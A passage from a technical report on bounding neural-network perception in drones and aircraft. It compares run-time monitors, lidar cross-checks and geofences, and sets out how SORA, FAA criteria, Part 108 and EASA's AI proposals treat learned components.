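- The cautious-label check rejects a spot if the network wavers between a safe and an unsafe label, such as tree and road. It tolerates doubt between tree and person, because the design counts people as acceptable under a slow parachute descent.
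- The repeated-run check runs the network ten times with random parts switched off and treats disagreement between the runs as doubt.

The network was trained on 200 images and tested on 70 from other video sequences, both clean and with five kinds of simulated damage. Each landing spot had a hazard score from 0 to 1, with 1 for any spot that contained a road, car or building. The safety gain is the average reduction in this score compared with opening the parachute immediately. The table shows results for the full-resolution check.

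| Image condition | Gain from network alone | Gain with check | Unsafe spots rejected | Safe spots rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.50 | 0.65 | 82% | 10.5% |
| Too bright | 0.40 | 0.54 | 86% | 16.5% |
| Fog | 0.33 | 0.43 | 66% | 20% |
| Motion blur | 0.32 | 0.35 | 94% | 50.5% |
| Shifted pixels | 0.50 | 0.63 | 70% | 14% |
| "Pixel trap" camera fault | 0.52 | 0.61 | 86% | 17% |

Every gain is positive, so on average the system chose better spots than the parachute alone would have. Beating the parachute alone is a low standard over a city, where the drone may be above a road when it fails. The check still accepted 18% of the unsafe spots it examined in clean images and 34% in fog.

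The other two monitors added little. On clean images, the repeated runs raised the gain from 0.646 to 0.650 but increased the average checking time from 2 to 35 seconds, and a failing drone may not have that long. The cautious labels caught 90% of unsafe spots but also rejected more of the safe ones, and the gain fell to 0.625. A stricter monitor can make the drone less safe, because it may reject a good spot and force the drone to use a worse one or the parachute.

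Under F3269, a system that chooses an emergency landing site is part of a recovery function, which must be assured. An 82% catch rate falls far short of that requirement. The monitor also uses the network it is checking, so a sharper image may not help if the network has never learned to recognise a certain road surface.

### Range and consistency tests

The simplest of the weaker checks use only the network's output. A monitor can reject a runway outline with an impossible shape, or an object that appears in one frame and vanishes in the next. Engineers can certify such rules in the normal way. But these checks would not detect that a network had missed a crane in every frame, because its output would be consistent.

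Inconsistent classifications can be a warning that perception is failing. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. As Jha and colleagues recount, the car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then repeatedly switched its classification between vehicle, bicycle and other or unknown object. With each change it stopped using the object's earlier movements to predict its path, so it never identified someone crossing the road. A test for changing labels would have raised an alarm seconds earlier, although a car that braked for every changed label might stop constantly.

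Jha and colleagues propose a much fuller consistency test, in which the monitor shares the main system's sensors. The system uses a model of its surroundings to predict what each sensor should report next. If a reading differs slightly from the prediction, the system makes a small correction to the model. A large difference means that a sensor has failed, the model is wrong or something unexpected has happened, and a slower reasoning process works out which. Suppose a car is following a van with a bicycle painted on its rear doors, and as the car gets closer, the detector changes its label from van to bicycle. Because the model predicted a van, the system investigates, and it rejects the new label using a rule that bicycles may not use the freeway.

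Jha and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when the network has a consistent blind spot. If the network never detects red cars, the model contains none, the system predicts none, and the sensor readings appear to match the prediction until the car hits one. They propose removing such faults before service with a few million miles of simulated driving. This is the least convincing part of the proposal, because a simulator tests only the objects and conditions that its builders thought to include. The 2020 proposal was also purely conceptual, with no case study.

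### A second sensor

Two programs that read the same camera can both fail when the sun dazzles it. Different kinds of sensor are more likely to fail separately, which matters because even a small share of failures with a common cause can dominate the failure rate of the combined system. But having several sensors doesn't help if the software combines their data badly, as in the Uber car, which had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

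*Perception Simplex* (2022) uses a second sensor, lidar, only to check for obstacles ahead that the car's learned detector may have missed. A conventional program does the checking, and it is simple enough for engineers to work out what it can detect and how far away. They can then derive a speed limit from that distance. The same reasoning works for the drone in the geofence example, which brakes at 4 m/s² after a half-second delay. If its lidar reliably detects obstacles 30 metres ahead, the drone can stop in time from speeds up to 13.6 m/s.

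The guarantee covers only obstacles that the lidar can detect. The car lidar in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* takes a reading every 0.136 degrees, so neighbouring readings are 7 centimetres apart at 30 metres. A thin pole or a hanging cable could fall between them. Lidar also can't easily tell a flat lawn from a flat road, and an emergency landing depends on that distinction.

Jha and colleagues doubt that a fully separate perception system is the right solution, because they expect it to receive less development effort than the main one and so to be less capable and less trustworthy. Fenn and colleagues cite this as a criticism of giving the monitor its own sensors. The two sides are closer than that suggests, because Jha and colleagues endorse independent monitors for last-second protection and for checking that the system is operating in suitable conditions. They object to relying on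 such monitors for everything. A crude monitor can also undo a good plan. If a car moves over to give a cyclist room, an independent lane-keeping monitor might steer it back towards the cyclist.

### Unsuitable conditions and unfamiliar images

A monitor can judge whether the network is likely to do well, instead of judging its report. It can do this by checking whether the aircraft is within the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a learned component is meant to work, such as daylight, clear weather and a certain range of heights. The monitor can check many of these conditions using an independent sensor and simple rules. Fenn and colleagues note that this works only if engineers understand what makes the network perform badly, and that they may not be able to define a perception function's domain completely.

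An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike the network's training data. It might catch a strange scene that no rule describes. Many such detectors are themselves learned, as Fenn and colleagues point out, so they raise the same problem as the network they monitor.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues compared these methods on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported a false one or drew a box that didn't match the true one closely enough. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

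Their three monitors worked as follows:

- The conditions monitor checked that the aircraft's position and attitude were within the normal range for a landing. It had no weather data.
- The image monitor measured brightness, colour saturation, edges and overall complexity, and rejected images with values that were extreme compared with the training images.
- The internal monitor recorded the values in the network's last layer when it had been right in training, and rejected results whose values fell outside those ranges.

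The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of accepted images on which the network was wrong.

| Monitor | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
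| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement each other, since together they caught nearly half of the errors. But the three monitors also rejected 41% of all images. They reduced accepted errors to 10.5% of all images, while rejecting 41% at random would have reduced them to 12.0%. A result that passed all three was still wrong about one time in six. Better designs may do better, because these monitors were deliberately simple and the test for a correct box was strict. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

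The image monitor did much better on some damaged images. With heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82% of them and the monitor rejected every one. In the densest fog, the monitor rejected 95% of images, although the network was right on 71%. With moderate frosted-glass blur, the monitor caught only about one error in six. The internal monitor was poor at detecting damage. With moderate noise, the network was wrong on 60% of images, and this monitor caught only 6% of those errors.

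Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss some of a network's errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated such a detector in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They mixed ordinary test images with unfamiliar ones in 54 combinations of image set and network, and used the known labels to reject every unfamiliar image and accept every familiar one. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of objects, the detector typically still missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed more when the images were altered by ordinary damage or a deliberate attack.

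The missed errors were on images from the familiar set. Fenn and colleagues call such inputs surprises, and argue that it is hard to specify a monitor for them because nobody knew about them beforehand.

The line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is also unclear. In one example from Guérin and colleagues, doubling the brightness of the images reduced a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A detector that rejected all these images would discard four correct answers for each wrong one. The researchers recommend judging a monitor by how many of the network's errors it catches, rather than by how many unusual images it recognises.

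### The network's own uncertainty

Most networks give a confidence score with each answer, but the score can be high when the answer is wrong. Recent work on landing tries to make these scores meaningful by having a network mark points on the image, such as the four corners of the runway, and draw an ellipse around each. If the network is well calibrated, 95% of the true corners lie inside the 95% ellipses. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) adds such ellipses to a network after training. The ellipses were well calibrated for runways, which appear in a limited range of positions and are rarely hidden from view.

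*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) combines calibrated uncertainty with a test from satellite navigation. A satellite receiver usually has more signals than it needs to calculate its position, so it can check whether they agree. The landing system can check the four runway corners its network locates in the same way. Their image coordinates give eight numbers, while the aircraft's position has only three unknowns. If the network misplaces one corner badly, no position fits all eight numbers well, and the system can reject the result.

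*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) also calculates how large a position error could be without the test detecting it. A designer needs a figure like this to set a trigger threshold. For example, if the undetected error could be 15 metres and the aircraft can tolerate only 10, the aircraft should abandon the approach. Halving the network's typical pixel error halves the largest undetected error, and marking four times as many points halves the part due to ordinary noise. When the system also has to estimate the aircraft's three angles from the image, the undetected error can be about ten times larger. With four corners, estimating the angles as well leaves only two spare measurements for detecting errors, instead of five.

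The calculation depends on how often the network misplaces a point and whether its stated uncertainty is accurate. Both have to be determined by testing, and the method had not yet been validated on real runway images. The check also can't catch errors that are consistent with each other. If the network mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway, all four corners may fit a position that is possible but wrong.

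The missing-reference argument applies only partly to this approach. The surveyed positions of the runway corners provide trusted information, but no equivalent exists for a crane that arrived yesterday.

Engineers can also calculate how far small changes to the input could shift a network's answer. In a simulated taxiing example, *GUARDIAN* (2026) computes the full range of positions the aircraft might be in if an attacker has altered the network's input by up to a fixed amount. A safety filter then chooses steering that is safe for the whole range. This prevented an attack that could otherwise have steered the aircraft off the runway. Each step took about 0.03 seconds. The protection applies only to changes up to the assumed size, and heavy fog may alter an image far more.

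### Correcting a doubtful report

Some designs from the car industry modify the network's output instead of rejecting it. One replaces an uncertain value with a safe one. For example, if a network's estimate of the road's grip is too uncertain, the car assumes the worst-case grip. A related design tolerates more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky.

Fenn and colleagues raise several objections to using this method in aircraft. It needs a worst-case value that engineers can establish independently. That is possible for grip, but the worst-case answer to "is the landing site clear?" is always no, and a drone that assumed this would never land. The uncertainty estimate also has to be reliable, so the method fails when a network is confidently wrong. To relax the margin in low-risk situations, the system must recognise them, which is often the same perception problem.

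They also think the relaxed version conflicts with aviation's fail-safe principles, which call for margins against conditions nobody foresaw. Small reductions in margin can add up over the years until an operation is much riskier than the one the authority approved. This objection is strongest against relaxing margins, since always substituting a cautious value is easier to defend where a suitable value exists.

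Another design enlarges the boxes that a network draws around objects. Suppose an object is 100 pixels wide and the box covers only the left 70. Software that stretches the box equally on both sides must make it 130 pixels wide to cover the whole object. Engineers can prove how much enlargement is enough for a given quality of match between box and object.

The proof does not cover objects the network has missed, because there is no box to enlarge. It also relies on the quality of match measured during development, and the match may be worse in service. Fenn and colleagues therefore consider enlargement insufficient without other protection, such as a second detector with different sensors. For collision avoidance, missing an aircraft is usually more dangerous than slightly misplacing it, so enlargement addresses the less serious error.

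### Where the complex function ends

A camera image usually passes through ordinary software, which may crop it, resize it and adjust the contrast, before it reaches the network. The monitor also needs clean data, but Fenn and colleagues warn against giving it the same processed image unless the processing software meets the monitor's assurance level. If a bug makes that software repeatedly send an old frame of an empty field, the monitor and the network both receive a clear but outdated picture. A contrast adjustment could also hide the fog that the monitor is meant to detect.

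The designer could draw the boundary of the complex function around the network alone, but all the software before and after it would then have to meet the higher assurance level, which adds work. It takes less work to send the raw image to the monitor through an assured input manager and keep routine image adjustments for the network inside the complex function. The monitor may then finish its check earlier or later than the network, so the designer has to make sure their results are for the same frame. An aircraft flying at 20 metres per second and capturing ten frames a second moves two metres between frames.

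### When perception can be bounded

A learned perception function is much easier to bound if the aircraft has a simple, independent measurement of the same quantity. In 2020, Darren Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace demonstrated this with a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by estimating its distance from the centreline from camera images. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a similar task, in which the network also estimates the angle between the aircraft and the centreline.

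Cofer's team gave the aircraft three other ways to estimate its distance from the centreline. The preferred one added up velocity measurements from satellite navigation. Another found the painted line with conventional image processing, and could also correct the satellite estimate. The last used inertial sensors when neither of the others was available. The system continually selected the estimate with the smallest expected error, which matters because some estimates get worse with time. In half a minute, a velocity error of 0.1 metres per second produces a position error of 3 metres, and an acceleration error of 0.02 m/s² produces one of 9 metres.

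If the selected estimate showed that the aircraft might leave the safe area, the system slowed or stopped it. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft blocks the runway less often. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, but the system used it only to help decide when to resume after an intervention. This is a sensible use of the least trustworthy monitor, since the others still work if it is wrong.

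Collins Aerospace and its university partners tested the monitors on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. They deliberately trained the network badly to produce unsafe behaviour. One version learned only from morning images and then taxied at four in the afternoon. Another learned only from afternoon images and taxied at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both demonstrations. The team presented individual runs rather than a failure rate, so the tests show that the design can work but don't measure its reliability.

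The aircraft could also stop, which requires no perception. A safe response like this lets the designer make the monitor strict. If an aircraft can always climb away from a landing, for example, a monitor that rejects too many good images wastes fuel and time. The monitor must still catch the network's errors, and the aircraft will run short of fuel after enough failed approaches.

| What the network reports | Independent measurement | Safe response without perception |
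|---|---|---|
| Distance from a taxiway centreline | Satellite position and a map | Stop |
| Position on approach to a known runway | Satellite position, where available | Climb away while fuel lasts |
| A large obstacle ahead of a multirotor | Lidar or radar | Stop and hover |
| An aircraft that broadcasts its position | The broadcast | None that always works, since any turn may be the wrong one |
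| An aircraft that does not broadcast | Radar, if the drone can carry it | None that always works |
| A clear landing site in a city | None for people or traffic | None, since a parachute may come down on a road |

For the last case, changing the operation may work better than improving the monitor. If the operator surveys and fences emergency landing sites before the flight, the drone needs only its position and a map to reach one. It still would not detect anyone who had climbed the fence, so the operator would have to keep people out or use a drone light enough not to kill anyone it lands on.

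## What do aviation authorities accept today?

No aviation authority appears to have formally accepted F3269 as a means of compliance, a recognised way of showing that an aircraft meets a rule. In the scope of the first edition, from 2017, ASTM envisioned that applicants would use it this way when they put complex functions into routine operation.

The FAA can accept an industry standard for a new drone rule through a public notice. For example, in *Accepted Means of Compliance; Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2022), it accepted ASTM F3586-22, with some additions of its own, for drones that broadcast their identity. There seems to be no such notice for ASTM F3269.

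*Formulation of means of compliance to Special Condition Light UAS*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), is a table of the methods and industry standards that the agency recognises for drone designs. It did not include F3269 in November 2025. Transport Canada's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Safety Assurance Declaration and Pre-Validated Declaration Processes* (2025) lists ARP4754A and another ASTM practice, F3230, as recognised standards for safety assessment, but not F3269.

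A designer can still propose F3269 for a particular aircraft but cannot count on its being accepted. The FAA agrees on many methods of compliance in issue papers, which it writes for one project and does not normally publish, so an applicant may already have used the standard without any public record.

The texts that matter for bounded and learned functions differ widely in legal force:

| Text | Standing in early December 2026 |
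|---|---|
| EU drone regulation 2019/947 | Law |
| SORA 2.5, a risk assessment for drone flights | Accepted method in the EU, though an operator may propose another |
| FAA criteria for the Wing Hummingbird drone | Binding for that model only |
| Part 108, the US rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight | Proposed, with the final version under White House review |
| EASA's AI proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Proposed |
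| EASA's AI concept papers | Guidance |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | Plan |
| F3269 and the machine-learning standard ARP6983/ED-324 | Voluntary industry work |

### Containing a drone in Europe

European law requires a risk assessment for drone flights that are too risky for the general rules but do not need full certification. Most operators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. The current version, 2.5, appears in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). SORA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours.

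The operator first rates the risk to people on the ground, based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and then the risk of meeting other aircraft. The two ratings determine a level from I to VI, called the SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level). The higher the SAIL, the more evidence the operator needs that the flight will stay under control.

This evidence concerns the operational volume, where the drone is meant to fly, and the ground risk buffer, a strip around it where the drone may come down if it leaves. A separate step, containment, protects people further away. The operator works out how far away to consider people by calculating how far the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. A drone with a top speed of 20 metres per second would cover 3.6 kilometres in that time, so the operator has to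 consider everyone within 5 kilometres.

The required strength of containment, which EASA calls robustness, depends on the drone's size, the SAIL and the people nearby. These are the requirements for a drone up to 3 metres across and slower than 35 metres per second, if the operator cannot assume that buildings would shelter people from it:

| SAIL | Under 500 people per km², no crowd above 40,000 | Under 5,000 per km², no crowd above 40,000 | Under 50,000 per km², crowds up to 400,000 | No upper limit |
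|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | Low | Medium | High | Not allowed under SORA |
| III | Low | Low | Medium | Not allowed under SORA |
| IV | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| V and VI | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The density is an average over the surrounding area, and the crowd limit applies within 1 kilometre of the operational volume. Down each column, the fence can be weaker as the evidence about the aircraft gets stronger. The assurance levels involve the same trade between a complex function and its guard, but here the authorities have already specified how much weaker the fence can be for a given level of evidence.

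### Why a simple fence is enough

At low and medium robustness, no probable single failure of the drone or of an outside system supporting the flight may take the drone out of its operational volume. Alternatively, the designer can show that the drone leaves this volume less than once in 1,000 flight hours. A failure is probable if engineers expect it at least once in the life of the item. At high robustness, the first rule also covers failures that are only remotely likely, and the limit in the second drops to once in 10,000 hours.

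Suppose the designer of a small multirotor adds a separate unit like NASA's Safeguard, with its own battery and satellite receiver, which cuts power to the motors at the edge of the flight volume. If the autopilot steers the drone outwards, the unit stops it, and if the unit breaks, the autopilot still keeps the drone inside. The drone leaves the volume only if both fail. This is true whether the autopilot is a neural network, a cheap imported part or a certified product.

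Both units can also fail from a shared cause. If interference shifts their satellite positions by 200 metres, that one outside failure can take the drone over the boundary. The designer could add a second kind of position measurement, or end the flight whenever the satellite signals disagree with the drone's other sensors.

A broken fence also has to come to someone's attention. Suppose the unit breaks once in 1,000 hours on average and a technician inspects it every 100 hours. A breakdown then lasts about 50 hours before anyone finds it, so the unit is out of action 5% of the time. With an autopilot that heads for the edge once in 100 hours, broken fence units alone would let the drone escape at a rate of

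1/100 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

This rate meets the limit for low and medium robustness but is five times too high for the strictest level. If the unit tested itself before every one-hour flight, a breakdown would last half an hour on average and the rate would fall to 5 × 10⁻⁶. A ten-second self-test would therefore lower the rate more than a large improvement in the unit's reliability.

The rule on single failures does not cover everything that can go wrong in a neural network. EASA describes a failure as an occurrence that affects the operation of a component, but a network may steer the wrong way without having a faulty component. Europe's older rule covered software errors separately. sUAS News' *Proposed Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 MOC Light-UAS.2511-01* (2021) reproduces part of that rule, which applied if the risk in the area next to the operation was significantly higher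 than the risk inside it. The rule required a recognised development standard for any software whose errors could directly take the drone beyond the ground risk buffer.

The word "directly" limits which software the development standard covers. When a separate unit ends the flight, an error in the network cannot by itself take the drone past the buffer. The standard then applies to the fence unit's program, which only has to compare a position with a map, and not to the network. In the current British version, the UK CAA's *COR*, staying inside the buffer is a separate criterion that applies at medium and high robustness but not at low.

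High robustness can be achieved without software. For example, EASA accepts a tether that physically prevents the drone from leaving its operating area. For free flight, the closest equivalent is a crude recovery such as cutting the motors, the approach DLR's ALAADy study took with cargo aircraft.

The method for proving containment was less settled than the requirements themselves. EASA adopted a method for the previous version, SORA 2.0, in May 2022. According to EASA's guidelines for design verification, the agency had to check a design itself only if no method based on the designer's own declaration applied. For low and medium containment under version 2.5, EASA's November 2025 table listed the method as "ongoing". Applicants at that time still had to agree with the authority on how to show that a drone met the requirements.

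### People underneath the drone

A fence does not protect the people inside it, so SORA also sets 17 safety objectives, which the operator must meet more thoroughly as the SAIL rises. One requires system safety and reliability to be considered in the design.

| SAIL | Evidence about safe design | Usual source of design evidence | Alternative: flight hours without loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
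| I | None that the authority must see | None | 30 |
| II | None that the authority must see | None | 300 |
| III | Low | Designer's statement of compliance | 3,000 |
| IV | Medium | EASA design verification report | Not considered feasible |
| V and VI | High | EASA type certificate | Not considered feasible |

At SAIL I and II, the two lowest levels, an operator can fly a learned autopilot behind a good fence without showing the authority any evidence of how it was trained. However, EASA gives extra guidance for novel or complex SAIL II designs with very little operating experience, which may well include a new neural autopilot.

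The flight hours offer a way to reach SAIL III without explaining the software. Flying 3,000 hours with no loss of control is enough to show, with 95% confidence, a rate below one loss of control per 1,000 flight hours. The hours must cover the full range of conditions in which the operator wants to fly, and the designer must confirm that later changes to the drone do not undermine the result. An operator can also collect the hours in service. In EASA's example, an operator approved to fly over up to 500 people per square kilometre completes 3,000 hours with no loss of control, and could then fly over up to 5,000 people per square kilometre under otherwise identical conditions.

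Learned autopilots become difficult to approve at SAIL IV. Another tenfold step would need about 30,000 failure-free hours, and EASA does not consider this kind of testing feasible at that level. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported in 2023 that EASA's draft method for SAIL IV called for development assurance at level C, which a neural network cannot meet. The same draft used ASTM standard F3309-21 to appraise the design, so EASA has no general objection to ASTM's work.

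A bound might help at this level if it prevented loss of control as well as escape. Under the usual rules for dividing assurance levels, a level C guard could leave the network with no fixed minimum level. SORA does not guarantee this credit, and the designer would have to persuade EASA that the guard covers every way the network could lose control of the aircraft, while a geofence covers only one of them.

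### Proving a drone by flying it

The FAA has its own certification route for drones that do not fit the rules for ordinary aircraft. In a durability and reliability programme, the manufacturer flies the drone for long enough, in hard enough conditions, to show that it can be trusted. The FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* describes the process as the first of its kind in the world.

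The Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) sets out the requirements for one model, Wing Aviation's Hummingbird delivery drone. The drone weighs about 15 pounds, cruises at up to 68 knots and flies over people beyond the pilot's sight. One pilot may supervise 20 of them. Three short clauses on software require Wing to test all software that may affect safety, keep track of every version, and record defects and changes.

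Developers do not have to show the links between requirements and code that DO-178C calls for. The Air Line Pilots Association wanted the FAA to require automated systems to meet a failure rate such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA declined to prescribe a rate, citing the drone's size, speed, height and operating limits.

The flight tests are demanding. They must cover the worst combinations of weight, wind, temperature and other conditions, with the highest number of drones per pilot, and without requiring exceptional skill or alertness from the pilot. Wing must report every flight a drone makes after it starts the programme, so the company cannot leave out the bad ones. No failure during the tests may lead to loss of flight, loss of control, loss of containment or an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area.

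Under these conditions, a drone can fail the FAA's test even when its run-time assurance system works as it should under F3269. "Loss of flight" includes opening a parachute that brings the drone down outside the designated recovery zone. If a network steers the drone toward a building and the monitor opens a parachute, the drone fails the test even if it lands gently in an empty field outside that zone.

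The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, argued that a landing started by an onboard health monitor should not count as a failure if the drone demonstrably lands somewhere safer. The FAA agreed that such systems may improve safety but kept the rule, because the test measures the reliability of the whole system and a separate test covers what happens after a failure. After each failure, the FAA will decide whether the manufacturer needs to fly more hours or start again from zero, depending on how much redesign is necessary.

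The FAA's position makes sense if the aim is to find out how often the drone gets into trouble, because a parachute cannot then make up for a poor autopilot. But it favours recoveries by the monitor over recoveries by parachute. If the monitor steers the drone back on course and the flight ends where the manufacturer planned, the test can still count as a success, however many times the monitor intervened. An authority would also have to ask for the number of interventions to know how much the network depended on the monitor.

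The criteria also contain two tests of the protection itself. Probable failures, including loss of satellite positioning or the control link, must not lead to loss of control or containment. A manufacturer that requests approval for a geofence must also show by test that the fence works "in all operating conditions". The imaginary delivery drone, with no working monitor between 20 and 30 metres, would fail this second test unless its designer added a monitor for that band or excluded the band from the drone's operating conditions.

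The sharpest dispute was over landing. The FAA had proposed that a drone that cannot abort a landing must be shown to always stay well clear of any person or obstacle on the ground. Wing and three industry groups replied that no human or machine could meet a standard containing the words "any" and "always". The FAA said that the words were only for emphasis, and that a landing is acceptable if it does not create an unsafe condition. It still expects the drone's automation to detect hazards on or near the ground, including in emergencies, because the automation replaces the pilot's decisions.

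Flight testing replaces evidence about the training process with evidence about the finished aircraft, whether or not the network is bounded. This approach suits a fixed network better than one the developer often retrains. It also leaves rare situations untested, such as a child running under a landing drone once in 50,000 deliveries.

### Declarations instead of certificates

Wing applied for its type certificate in September 2018, and the criteria took effect in February 2024. Agreeing on what to test took more than five years, and a drone may be obsolete by then. The FAA's proposed Part 108, published in August 2025, would drop the type certificate requirement for most such drones.

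Under the proposal, drones of up to 1,320 pounds could fly beyond the pilot's sight at or below 400 feet. The manufacturer would declare that the design meets industry consensus standards that the FAA has accepted, and the FAA would accept the declaration. The final version went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 and was still there on 3 December 2026, so the rule was not yet law and its final wording could differ from the proposal.

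The effect on learned components depends mainly on which standards the FAA accepts. If it accepted F3269 as it stands, a manufacturer could declare an assured monitor, switch and recovery function around a network, even if there were no evidence of how the network was developed. The bound would replace evidence about the network more completely than under any other regulatory route for aircraft of that size. If the FAA accepted only software development standards, such as ASTM's practice for dependable drone software, the network would have to meet them, and a monitor would be optional.

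The FAA could also accept F3269 with additions, as it did with the identification standard. Obvious additions would be a maximum rate of missed interventions and a test of how often the network requires intervention.

Manufacturers may have to wait for the FAA to accept standards even after a rule is final. The remote identification rule took effect in April 2021, but the FAA did not accept the ASTM standard until August 2022. Part 108 would need standards for a whole aircraft.

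Canada relies on manufacturers' declarations for small and medium drones. For flights beyond the pilot's sight over unpopulated areas, the manufacturer declares that the drone meets the technical standard, and Transport Canada can ask for the evidence later. Over sparsely populated areas, Transport Canada must first accept the manufacturer's proposed method, and the manufacturer then has two years to carry it out and make the declaration. A designer could therefore propose F3269 for one drone without waiting for general recognition.

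A company that sold only the fence would still be responsible for the rest of the aircraft. Transport Canada gives the example of a parachute manufacturer, whose declaration covers the complete drone with the parachute installed. The manufacturer has to know enough about the other parts to be confident that the complete drone meets the standard. A fence manufacturer would need to know, for example, how fast the drone can fly and whether the fence and the autopilot share a power supply.

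If the original approval required a development standard for a function, Transport Canada expects the manufacturer to test software updates to that function using the standard's methods. An unassured network inside a bound would have no such methods to repeat, but the manufacturer would still have to recheck the assumptions about the network that the bound depends on.

### What EASA proposes for learned components

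None of the drone rules above was written with neural networks in mind. EASA's first attempt at rules that address them is Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. EASA wants the specifications to serve the aviation domains that the Act identifies, and perhaps later the other aviation domains.

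EASA's paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities summarised the approach and sorted AI into four levels by the role people keep (EASA, 2026). The examples for the power-line drone are hypothetical.

| Level | Role of the AI | Power-line drone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information with no link to a decision | Files inspection photographs by pylon |
| 1 | Assists a person | Marks a possible crane for the remote pilot |
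| 2 | Acts under human oversight | Steers while the pilot watches and can override it |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention in real time | Steers alone beyond the pilot's reach |

Much of the interest in run-time assurance concerns level 3, where no person can rescue the aircraft. EASA's guidance is least mature for that level. Issue 2 of its concept paper, published in March 2024, refined the guidance for level 1 and added guidance for level 2.

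The 2024 paper covered supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in unlabelled data. In September 2026, EASA still listed reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), large language models and logic-based AI as emerging technologies for discussion at its AI conference. A network that recognises runways therefore fits EASA's existing ideas far better than an autopilot trained by reinforcement learning, and the 2025 proposal may not cover such an autopilot.

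EASA asks for evidence from the whole life of the system. The developer must state what the component is for and the conditions in which it may operate, and show how the data were selected, labelled and protected and whether they represent those conditions. Tests must show that the network performs well on new inputs and tolerates disturbances. Monitoring must continue after the aircraft enters service to detect declining performance and changes in the data. EASA examines the training because the behaviour of a learned model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it.

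EASA's approach is almost the opposite of F3269's, which treats the network as unassured and bases the safety case on the safeguards around it. EASA's framework includes monitoring, but also calls for evidence about data and training. EASA advises authorities to consider these parts together instead of as separate checklists. A designer who offered only a monitor would not provide most of what EASA asks for.

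A bound can still reduce the developer's work. EASA says that the effort should match both the safety risk and "the degree of reliance" on the AI. An aircraft relies less on a steering network if a conventional autopilot can take over at any moment. The 2024 concept paper included safety risk mitigation, such as a monitor on the network's output with a traditional backup, for cases in which the developer could only partly explain the network or provide the expected evidence about its training. The mitigation compensated for those gaps, but the developer still had to complete the rest of the assessment.

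EASA goes further for tools that approved organisations use, such as a program that helps engineers find defects in photographs. Such a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its results. The reasoning is the same as in Sha's sorting example, and it works for tools because there is time to check every result before anyone relies on it.

EASA published the proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, as a further step towards rules. It had planned a second formal proposal for 2026, to incorporate the general specifications into the rules for particular parts of aviation. In its September account of recent work, EASA mentioned only the first proposal. Until EASA adopts final specifications, a developer can use the drafts to prepare for discussions with the agency, but cannot claim compliance with them as a legal right.

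### The American roadmap and the industry standard

The FAA has published less detail. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles for developing approval methods and favours starting with low-risk uses. It distinguishes "learned" AI, whose behaviour is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. A designer cannot show compliance with a roadmap, so a bound earns no formal credit under it. The distinction is still useful because evidence about training can describe a fixed network for as long as it flies. An adaptive controller changes after training, so its safety case has to rely more on the bound.

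The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have spent several years drafting a joint standard for fixed networks, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software, and it sets out a process for requirements, data, training and verification that works alongside ARP4754. EASA's table of recognised standards for drone designs did not include it in November 2025, and even a finished edition would be voluntary until an authority accepted it.

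The standard could make bounding more useful. At present, developers have almost no way to show that a neural network meets a level C requirement. With an accepted process for learned components, a designer could put a level A guard around a network and develop the network to level C. The guard would then reduce the evidence needed for the network to an amount its developers could supply.
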